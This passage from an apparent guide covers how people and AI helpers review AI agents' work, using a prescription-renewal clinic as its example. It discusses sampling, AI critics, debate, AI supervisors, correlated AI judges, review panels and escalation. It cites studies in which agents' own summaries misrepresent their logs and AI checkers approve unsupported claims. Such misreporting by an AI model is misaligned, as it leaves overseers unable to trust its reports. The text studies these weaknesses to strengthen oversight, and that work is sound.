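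The first estimate of the error rate comes from the random sample. If reviewers find *k* errors in *n* logs, the rate is roughly *k* / (*n* × *s*), where *s* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Six errors in 1,000 logs suggest a rate of 0.6% if reviewers catch everything, but about 1% if they catch 57.1%. Without this correction, the agent appears to make fewer errors when reviewers miss more of them. The deployer has to measure *s* separately, for example with seeded errors.

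Reading a log is worth the money if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than the cost of reading it, where *H* is the harm that a catch prevents, in dollars. At the clinics, each reading takes two minutes of a pharmacist's time, which costs $2. With the 90% detection rate from the comparison above, reading a renewal of a kidney-dependent drug pays off if catching an error prevents more than $74 of harm, compared with $1,000 for other renewals. A wrong dose that puts someone in hospital costs far more than either amount, while a renewal that arrives a day late may cost less than both. Putting a price on harm to a patient is uncomfortable, and the clinics may prefer to decide that some errors justify review at any price. But a clinic that reads only a tenth of its logs has already made this trade-off, at least implicitly.

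*H* also depends on when the review happens, since a monthly sample may turn up a wrong dose only after the patient has taken it. When an error could have serious and irreversible consequences, it makes sense to review the case before the action takes effect. Sampling afterward is suitable for finding errors that can still be corrected and for checking whether the agent is getting worse.

Any plan that reduces review over time should set the sample as a number of logs, not only as a percentage. If a service handles 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 50 logs, and even a reviewer who misses nothing would need a year to reach the 598 logs in the first table. For a service with 100,000 renewals a month, the same 5% is 5,000 logs, which is plenty.

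The other rule is to start again after a significant change. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its refusals overly cautious. That may well be sensible, but the new version would approve cases that the old one sent to a physician, and the old results are little evidence of how well it would handle them. The same applies when a provider replaces the underlying model or a clinic adds new drugs. Physicians could go back to reviewing every case of the newly approved kinds for a while, and keep sampling the rest as before.

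## Using AI to help a reviewer who is not an expert

A deployer might give the clerk an AI helper, hoping that the two together can do a pharmacist's job. The helper could read all 10,000 of the clinics' logs every month, and its training covers far more pharmacology than any clerk knows. In experiments, AI help has supplied some of the knowledge that non-experts lacked, mainly when it found evidence for them to read. When it also gave them a conclusion, they often accepted it even when it was wrong.

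*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a "sandwich" experiment for testing such help. A non-expert who can neither do the task nor judge the result alone supervises an AI model using the help being tested. An expert then scores the result. The gap between this result and one produced under expert supervision shows how much expert knowledge the help failed to replace. Cotra described the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues took it up in 2022. The experiment requires an expert who knows the right answer, so it can't directly test help with work that no human expert can judge.

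### Summaries of the log

The simplest way for an AI system to help is to read the log and summarize what seems important. Usually the agent writes this summary itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measured how much such summaries contain in 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. A model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

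These figures aren't alarming in themselves, because a summary has to leave most things out. But the reports covered about as much of the work in sessions that later needed human correction as in other sessions, so a reader couldn't use coverage to spot the sessions likely to need correction. Also, the further the agent strayed from its original plan, the more closely the reports resembled that plan.

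A second AI system could compare the summary with the log, but it may miss many unsupported claims. In the same study, a human coder checked 99 claims that simple matching rules had mostly failed to settle, and found that the log did not support 63 of them. The AI checker had accepted 37 of those 63, and its approval would have given a clerk more confidence in a false report.

A helper can instead take the reader to the evidence. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. Someone who asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, for example, could see if the agent had searched the wrong location. In 96 runs that the researchers examined by hand, only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The tool found 86% of the pages that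 mattered. In a test with 14 people, those who completed a task correctly did so faster and with less effort when they used the tool, but the test doesn't show that people catch more errors with it.

### Critics, and why evidence helps more than a verdict

An AI critic reads the work and lists suspected errors, and the reviewer decides which of them are real. McAleese and colleagues showed in 2024 that critics could find more bugs in code than unaided people. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that the critics also invented bugs, and that a person working with a critic listed fewer invented bugs than the critic alone.

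Newer critics find many errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed. One paper, for example, no longer stated that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Omissions matter in agents' work too. For example, the prescription agent may never have looked for a blood test.

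Litvak did not measure how many objections were wrong, but the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers, or about 70 per paper. A non-expert would struggle to sort through that many, especially since some may be made up. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers occasionally made specific, confident criticisms of figures they had not been shown.

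*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested different ways of presenting AI help. Online workers who had not been selected for fact-checking skill judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict, and different groups of workers saw different parts of its output. The study focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest and its accuracy was only 60.5%.

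Individual workers judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% with the search results and selected quotations, the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. Workers given this help did not see the fact-checker's verdict. The help raised accuracy when that verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3% without help) and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

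Workers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, at about 85%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so there was no reliable gain overall. Warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent this. So a deployer should be wary of a screen that puts "dose acceptable" at the top, even if the evidence is available underneath.

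### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems defend opposite answers and reply to each other's arguments over several rounds, after which a person chooses between them. At the clinics, one system might argue that a renewal is safe and the other that it is dangerous. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. If so, the clerk wouldn't have to find the old blood test because the opposing system would bring it up.

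Debate between stronger models helped weaker judges in early experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) and others, where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate could help in this setting by bringing out evidence from the passage. Later studies that gave the debaters no such advantage found smaller or inconsistent gains. A clerk who hasn't read the log is somewhat like a judge who hasn't seen the passage, but the clerk also doesn't know pharmacology, and quoting more of the log won't provide that knowledge.

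*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with non-experts on ten scientific and technological topics. The study included 507 people across several conditions, and about half of them started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges were still far from a reliable check.

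People who instead questioned a single AI adviser did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is a harsh comparison because the adviser had to defend an answer the researchers assigned to it, right or wrong, while a deployed helper would normally argue for the answer it rates as correct. But it does show that a persuasive adviser can make people less accurate when it is wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), some advisers argued against people's initial views about COVID-19. Among people who had started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

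Jain's experiment also included a simple debate, in which workers saw one full argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The debate neither helped nor misled them, and the researchers suggest that the workers may have ignored it. Debate seems safer than a single confident verdict, but it hasn't enabled non-experts to judge as well as experts. An organisation can't assume that a cheap AI judge could replace the human reviewer either. In Carro's study, debate raised one AI judge's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

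### An AI system that reads first

An AI first reader reviews every log, decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to people. Generalists have the same role in two-stage review.

Jain and colleagues tested a version of this on 1,918 sentences. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. If its confidence was above 62%, they used its answer. Otherwise, several people judged the sentence, and their most common answer was used. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Having people judge the 280 low-confidence sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%, and showing those people the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

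However, the published percentages imply that nobody reviewed roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors. By those percentages, about 125 of the 1,638 sentences the fact-checker kept were wrong, compared with about 43 of the 280 that went to people with evidence. Better help for reviewers can't fix errors they never see, so people also need to review some cases where the first reader is confident.

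In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI supervisors on logs from agents that paid refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records in a simulated online shop. In one test, 13 models each read 62 logs of runs they knew had failed, and named one action to replace in each. The researchers restored the shop to the moment of that action, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. They compared its success rate with the rate from five attempts in which it repeated its original action. The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. For five of the failed runs, no model's change led to success in any attempt.

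A plausible diagnosis could also make matters worse. In one run, the only fault was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine models changed the email, and the agent then succeeded at least four times out of five. Another model changed a correct refund, and the agent then failed all five times. When the agent repeated its original action, it had succeeded three times out of five. Someone who didn't know the shop's refund policy could easily have accepted the change to the refund.

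In a live test, five supervisors saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. The test mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that would have succeeded, and the supervisors didn't know which were which.

| Supervisor | Failing runs where it intervened | Rise in success rate on failing runs | Successful runs where it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
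| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors were much better at noticing problems than at fixing them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it read the same failed runs afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised them live. It often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Deployers should therefore test a supervisor on live runs instead of choosing the model that best explains past failures.

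Most runs in this test were heading for failure, whereas only one in 200 of the clinics' renewals is wrong. If Gemini's rates carried over, it would flag about 48 of the 50 errors each month, along with about 800 correct renewals. A pharmacist could read all of these in about 28 hours, which would be an excellent use of the time. But the false-alarm rate is uncertain, because two false alarms in 25 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Gemini may also do worse on renewals, since a rule about refunds is easier to state than a judgement about a patient. A clerk couldn't review the flags in the pharmacist's place, because only about one in 18 would mark a real error and the clerk might have no way to tell which.

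### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Studies of scientific reviewing show AI reviewers' strengths in more detail. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, to review 72 statistical projects by graduate students. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments.

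The AI reviewers raised plausible technical faults that people had missed. In some projects, the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. For example, it tested a model on simulated data instead of the real data, loaded the data in reverse order, or assumed that shares trade 365 days a year. A non-expert would have little chance of finding these faults alone.

On average, though, the AI reviewers raised only about a third of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All four versions missed the same 271 issues. The two largest groups of missed issues concerned whether the argument held together and what the statistical results meant. Human reviewers also recognised that a weekly pattern in COVID-19 data called for a different model, and that someone had forgotten to adjust share prices for stock splits. Lee and colleagues classed only 15 of the 271 as purely about the subject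 or its data, but interpreting a result and suggesting a better model also require knowledge of the field.

Written guidance changed what the AI looked for. In one semester, a version given a checklist and course materials criticised about 13 of 16 projects for lacking a simple model for comparison, while the version without them never did. But guidance did not detectably raise the share of concerns raised by humans that the AI also found. The counts are approximate because AI systems sorted the comments, and the researchers judged 75% of the matches clearly right and 7% wrong.

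In a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A criticism counted as good if it was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 met this standard with 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine, so the AI may have scored higher by raising only its strongest points. Still, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised.

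The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor problems. A non-expert can search a file to see whether something is really missing, but would have difficulty recognising an exaggerated problem or a misunderstood convention of the kind the fruit-fly agent broke.

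### Several AI reviewers may share the same blind spot

A clerk who can't judge one AI reviewer might ask several and trust the majority. This works well if the reviewers make independent mistakes, but often they don't. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one short statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

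Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the result above about 2.6.

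All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate, practically the same as its best member at 71.8%.

These were short language questions, some with debatable answers, so the numbers won't hold for every kind of review. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families did not remove the shared errors. Errors also overlapped more between two models that differed only in their random training seed than between different models on average. So it makes sense to use a different model from the agent's own, but that only partly solves the problem. A panel can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth only about 2.6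 votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

Several AI reviewers are more useful when their objections are pooled than when they vote. An error gets onto the pooled list if even one reviewer finds it, whereas a majority vote misses it if most reviewers do. That is why Litvak's systems caught 93 errors together, though none caught more than 71 alone. The models in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 83.3% of inserted errors together, compared with 71.6% for the best one alone. However, the pooled list also includes every reviewer's false objections, which someone has to judge.

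### When qualified reviewers add little

Replacing the clerk with a physician doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but leaves it to a physician to give them any diagnosis or advice. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. After each interview, g-AMIE wrote a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

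An experienced primary care physician then reviewed the case on a screen that other physicians had helped design. The screen showed the note and draft message beside the full interview. The physician could edit the note and message, and then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. This arrangement is close to ideal because the reviewer is qualified, the record is designed for review, and the source is easy to check.

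The physicians approved 93.3% of the messages, with or without edits. Reviewing took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But according to independent physicians, the edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. When early-career physicians had written the notes, edits improved the diagnosis in 12. One reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so edits were more likely to make them worse.

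The diagnosis scores don't capture all the value of the physicians' edits, which improved the follow-up recommendations and consistently removed invented details. The physicians had no training in this kind of review and couldn't question the patient directly, and physicians often disagree about what a good note looks like. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, expect better results with training. They have shown that a licence and a good screen aren't enough to improve the final decision, though not that physicians' review is useless.

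A later version of the system talked to real patients at a clinic in Boston and gave them possible diagnoses directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that physicians monitored those conversations continuously.

### How far to rely on the helper

The best argument for using AI to help reviewers is that agents can produce more work than people can review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe giving groups of coding agents a research topic and telling them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, paper drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review, and they doubted they had the ability to judge all of it. When even specialists can't keep up, a deployer may have to use AI review or leave the work unreviewed.

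AI help is also cheap and covers many fields. At Litvak's 30 cents a document, reading 10,000 logs would cost $3,000, compared with about $20,000 for pharmacists at $60 an hour. In mathematics, AI can even help with work beyond any one person's expertise, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, which it can't do for a dosing decision. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

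The main argument against relying on the helper is that the reviewer can't judge it. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the helper is right with probability *h*. The reviewer overrules a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Overruling improves accuracy only if the corrected errors outnumber the new ones:

(1 − *h*) × *b* > *h* × *a*, or *b* / *a* > *h* / (1 − *h*)

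Jain's fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences, so to improve on its overall accuracy, a reviewer would have to be more than seven times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. On the 280 doubtful sentences, it was right only 60.5% of the time, so a ratio just above 1.5 would be enough. This explains why people helped on the doubtful sentences even though they were less accurate overall.

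A reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones overrules both equally often, so the ratio is 1. If the helper is right more than half the time, this reviewer would do best never to overrule it, and would then add nothing to the review. As AI helpers improve, the required ratio rises, so reviewers need more knowledge to be useful. Jain's workers could meet the lower standard because an ordinary reader can often tell whether a quotation supports a sentence. A clerk usually can't tell whether a kidney result supports a dose.

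### What a non-expert can still check

A reviewer can answer some questions about an agent's work, or about an AI helper's objections, without domain expertise. The table shows how a clerk at the clinics could use these questions.

| Question | What the clerk does | What remains for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Is the objection based on a real entry? | Opens the cited line and compares the value, name and date | Whether the value matters |
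| Did the agent look at what it needed? | Searches for the step that opened the test result or attachment | Whether the agent understood it |
| Did it use the right source? | Checks the patient, period and search filters | Whether the source is good enough |
| Does the summary match the original? | Compares the patient's message with the agent's note | Whether a difference changes the decision |
| Is anything missing? | Goes through a pharmacist's list of required items | Anything that isn't on the list |

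Simple checks like these can find serious failures. In 17 of the 33 ReplayRCA failures that involved images, the agent never opened an attachment. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore listed an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A clerk who compared the note with the interview might have spotted the missing symptom without knowing anything about gallbladders. The pharmacist's list is also a useful backup for AI critics, which often overlook missing information.

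The clinics could build their procedure around these limits, though nobody has tested this. The helper would first show the clerk the relevant entries from the original systems, without a verdict. The clerk could put any renewal on hold, but could dismiss an AI system's objection only if it was based on a factual mistake, such as a blood test from another patient. All other objections would go to a pharmacist. This would prevent the clerk from overruling a correct warning just because the previous 17 were false.

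The clinics would also need to check periodically whether the assistance still improves reviewers' accuracy. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers after the workers had gained practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

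## Setting up a review panel

Some decisions about an agent are too large or too disputed for one reviewer. At the clinics, these include whether the agent may start renewing a new class of drugs, who is right when a pharmacist and a physician disagree, and what went wrong after a renewal harms a patient. Organisations often give such decisions to a panel, hoping that several people will catch what one would miss. That works only if the members know different things and the panel can act on a minority's objection.

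### What a panel needs the power to do

A panel that approves deployments must be able to refuse one or attach conditions. The charter template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an organisation's governance function the authority to do both and to halt any system. The template also requires a record of each decision with the reasons, alternatives and risks.

Disputed cases require quicker and narrower powers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions the agent has prepared. After an incident, the panel may also have to change the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists redesigning alerts, restricting where staff use the AI system, and suspending it during an investigation. A panel that can only advise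 must first find someone with these powers, while the agent keeps running.

### What a second and third member add

Suppose each of three reviewers catches 40% of an agent's errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss 21.6% of the errors (0.6³), so together they catch 78.4%. But suppose all three are clerks, and the 40% are the errors any clerk can see, while spotting the other 60% requires knowledge of pharmacology. Then they all catch the same errors, and the panel catches only 40%, even if it grows to ten clerks.

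If a pharmacist who also catches only 40% of errors replaces one clerk, and the clerks miss half of the errors the pharmacist catches, the panel's total rises to 60%. A deployer should therefore look at which errors each candidate found in the selection test, as well as how many. The best addition is whoever finds the most errors that the rest of the panel missed. The board overseeing Utah's prescription pilot has five AI specialists and no doctor, so its members risk missing the same errors as each other, as the three clerks did.

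The 78.4% figure also applies only if one objection is enough to stop a case. The table shows the results under other rules, assuming that misses are independent, each reviewer also objects to 10% of correct cases, and nobody changes their mind.

| Rule for stopping a case | Errors caught | Correct cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of three objects | 78.4% | 27.1% |
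| At least two of three object | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 6.4% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer, because each member is more likely to miss an error than to see it. Discussion can change this, since a member who has found a wrong dose can show it to the others. It still makes sense to let any member put a case on hold, and to vote only on what to do about it.

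### Twelve experts who missed the same error

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI system that judges teaching videos, gives an example of shared ignorance among reviewers. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The narrator of a video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong stage. All 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If each had had an independent 40% chance of catching the error, the chance of all 12 missing it would have been about 0.2%. The AI system flagged the error, but panels of AI judges also have shared blind spots.

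The experts scored every video twice. The second time, they saw the AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI system's scores by at least two points, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors. The experts' average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for roughly correct scores. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the roughly correct scores.

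However, the experts revised their own scores in only 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the 960 cases where the AI system was right. Someone who saw only the revisions could hardly have told which cases had errors. The experts' doubts were visible only because the researchers had asked about agreement separately. The low revision rate doesn't prove that the experts were timid, because an expert who had scored a video correctly the first time had no reason to change the score when the AI system got it wrong.

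A panel should do the same by having each member give a decision and rate their agreement with the agent. A rating of 1 or 2 can automatically put the case on hold. Dong and colleagues likewise suggest treating disagreement as a signal for further review. The 44% is probably optimistic for specialised work, since the researchers left out planted errors that nobody could have recognised from the video alone.

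### How many errors experts find

Academic journals ask experts to look for faults in papers before publication. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of how well this works, with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. The 522 people who reviewed the first paper found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The averages for the other two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

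Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two similar trials. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the other, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

These numbers may understate how many errors the reviewers could have found. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the *BMJ* trial, point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough reasons to reject a paper. Of the reviewers without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper after finding an average of only 2.13 major errors.

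If a panel finds three of an agent's nine faults and approves it once the provider has fixed those three, the agent goes into use with the other six. A panel that finds several serious faults should therefore ask for a new test instead of giving conditional approval, because there are probably more.

More reviewers would help somewhat. If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find about 5.7 of the nine. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone. The *BMJ* reviewers found a bias in how the study assigned patients to groups more often than any other error, and were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

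Short training is unlikely to make up for a missing specialist. Reviewers who attended a one-day workshop or used a self-teaching package found about three major errors in the second paper they reviewed, while untrained reviewers found 2.13, but the benefit was no longer clear about six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

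### One fake device, three ethics boards

In the United States, a research ethics board must approve many medical studies before they begin. Under federal rules, the board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and enough expertise to judge the research. Members must not have a conflict of interest with the project, and the board can refuse a study or demand changes. Many organisations would be happy to have a similar panel review their AI agents.

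*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes an undercover test of institutional review boards by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Investigators with no medical expertise invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery, then sent three real boards a vague plan for testing the device on people.

The first board approved the plan by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe" and said it needed no risk assessment, because the company claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared it. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The board asked the company to make the patients' consent form readable at a fifth-grade level, but never asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the plan.

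The other two boards refused. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and its manager worried that the device could cause infections. The other asked for the diagram where the surgeon would record the incision lines, and a member later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators gave up because they didn't know enough to invent convincing answers.

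Kutz doesn't report the members' qualifications, so the first board may have lacked expertise or been careless. The test also covered only three boards, chosen partly for their light paperwork. But it shows that a board can look proper and vote unanimously to approve something that other boards consider dangerous. The boards that refused had asked for the evidence behind the company's claims, which for an agent would mean the raw logs. Knowing to ask for the incision diagram probably took medical knowledge, but anyone could have searched the FDA's database. A panel can therefore have its non-specialists check claims against outside records. Even the two careful boards needed such checks, since none of the three questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

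A team that wants its agent approved has a reason to look for easy reviewers, so someone else should appoint the panel. In the GAO's test of ethics boards, the board that approved the study advertised its speed. The GAO also set up a fake board that promised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a trial involving invasive surgery. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) identifies the real board that approved the device as Coast IRB, which agreed the next month to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules.

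### Private judgments first

Panel members with different knowledge may still keep quiet if the others seem to agree. The FDA's advisory committees, which assess new drugs and devices, offer some evidence on how to prevent this. Until 2007, members voted aloud one after another, giving their reasons as they voted. Since then, they have voted at the same time and explained their votes afterwards.

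*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings before and after the change. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Discussions covered more varied information, members asked one another more questions, and quieter members spoke more. The committees' recommendations also seem to have improved. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn for safety or lack of effect fell from 8.6% to 3.4%. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest safety warning, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%.

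The comparison has no control group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around the same time. The newer drugs had also spent less time on the market. After adjusting for this difference, the fall in new boxed warnings was still statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals, which involved only 11 drugs, was not.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the same change to estimate how often members went along with earlier votes against their own assessment. About half were willing to do so, and about 9% of the votes cast in sequence were of this kind. Temporary members were more likely to do this than permanent ones. An outside specialist who joins a panel for one case is in much the same position as a temporary member, so the panel should get that person's opinion in writing before the meeting.

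A review panel can ask each member to read the case alone and submit a decision, a rating of agreement with the agent, and a short reason. Nobody sees the others' answers until all are in. The main drawback is the time this takes. If five members spend half an hour each on a case, the panel has used two and a half hours of work before it meets, so it can take only a small share of the reviewers' cases.

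### When the only specialist is outvoted

A private vote protects a specialist from pressure, but the other members can still outvote the specialist. Suppose the clinics' pharmacist catches 60% of a certain kind of dosing error and the other four members catch none. A majority vote will stop none of these errors unless the pharmacist can persuade two other members. If the pharmacist can put a case on hold alone, the panel can stop 60% of them.

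A specialist's persuasiveness may depend on when they speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices where the vote was split. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. The study covers only one panel, but it is easy to have everyone submit a private judgment and then let the specialist speak first.

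The specialist shouldn't have a permanent veto. A pharmacist can be wrong, or may worry so much about a rare side effect that patients go without a drug they need. A reasonable compromise is to let the pharmacist delay a case for five working days by writing down the suspected fault and the evidence that would confirm it or rule it out. During that time, a second pharmacist from outside the clinics would examine the logs, and then the panel would vote again. Urgent cases would need a faster route.

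Delays can do harm too. If the panel sees 30 correct cases a month and the pharmacist objects to 10% of them, about three will be delayed unnecessarily. A week's delay usually does little harm when it holds up a new deployment, but it could leave a patient without tablets if it holds up a renewal. The clinics could reduce that risk by having a physician handle the patient's treatment while the panel debates the agent.

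If the panel overrules the specialist, it should record the objection and its reasons for going ahead. The clinics can later check who was right, and anyone investigating an incident will know that someone had warned of it. But some people may object to everything to protect themselves, and others may keep quiet to avoid contradicting their manager on record. If the panel keeps everyone's private judgments, a recorded objection looks more routine. None of these procedures has been tested on panels that review AI agents.

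### A panel for the clinics

The clinics might settle on the rules below.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | A pharmacist, a physician, a clerk, the operations manager and an independent engineer who understands agents. The provider's staff answer questions but have no vote |
| Quorum | Three members, including the pharmacist for any question about drugs |
| Raw logs | Every member can open any log. The panel reads some that the pharmacist picks and some drawn at random |
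| Outside specialists | The pharmacist or physician can call one in, who gives a written opinion before the meeting |
| Power to stop | Any member can pause the agent for the type of renewal in dispute. Only the panel can restart it |
| Written reasons | The decision, evidence, rejected alternatives, objections and a date for looking at it again |

The quorum has to include the pharmacist. If any three of the five members could decide, four of the ten possible groups would have no pharmacist.

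Suppose the provider wants the agent to renew kidney-dependent drugs without a pharmacist's approval. The provider reports that physicians agreed with the agent in 490 of 500 test renewals. In their private judgments, four panel members approve the change and the panel's pharmacist objects. The pharmacist has opened some of the logs and found that the agent accepts any kidney test on file, however old. The physicians saw the kidney test results without their dates, so their 98% agreement doesn't measure this error.

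The pharmacist puts the request on hold, and the engineer searches all 500 logs. In 60 of them, the agent relied on a test more than a year old. The panel meets again and records its decision:

> The panel approved the agent to renew prescriptions for patients who have had a kidney test in the past 12 months. The agent must leave all other requests for a pharmacist, because 60 of 500 test renewals relied on older results. The panel rejected the alternative of putting a warning in the record because the prescription could go out before anyone read it. The operations manager objected that 12 months is too strict. Before launch, the provider must repeat the test renewals with the dates of the kidney results visible. The panel will review the limit again in three months.

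The clinics renew about 1,000 kidney-dependent prescriptions a month. If 12% of them rely on old tests, as in the provider's sample, the pharmacist will receive about 120 requests a month because of the condition. At two minutes each, these will take four hours.

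## Escalating a case to someone who can judge it and act

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more knowledge or more authority. The panel's condition on kidney tests sends cases to the pharmacist automatically. In other cases, a clerk who sees something odd in a log has to decide whether to interrupt the pharmacist, who may be busy or may need a physician's decision.

Escalation can fail in three ways. The first reader may not see the problem, the recipient may not know enough to judge it, or the person who can judge it may have no power to stop the agent. Each failure needs its own remedy. For example, training clerks to notice more problems achieves little if the pharmacist they alert can't stop a prescription renewal.

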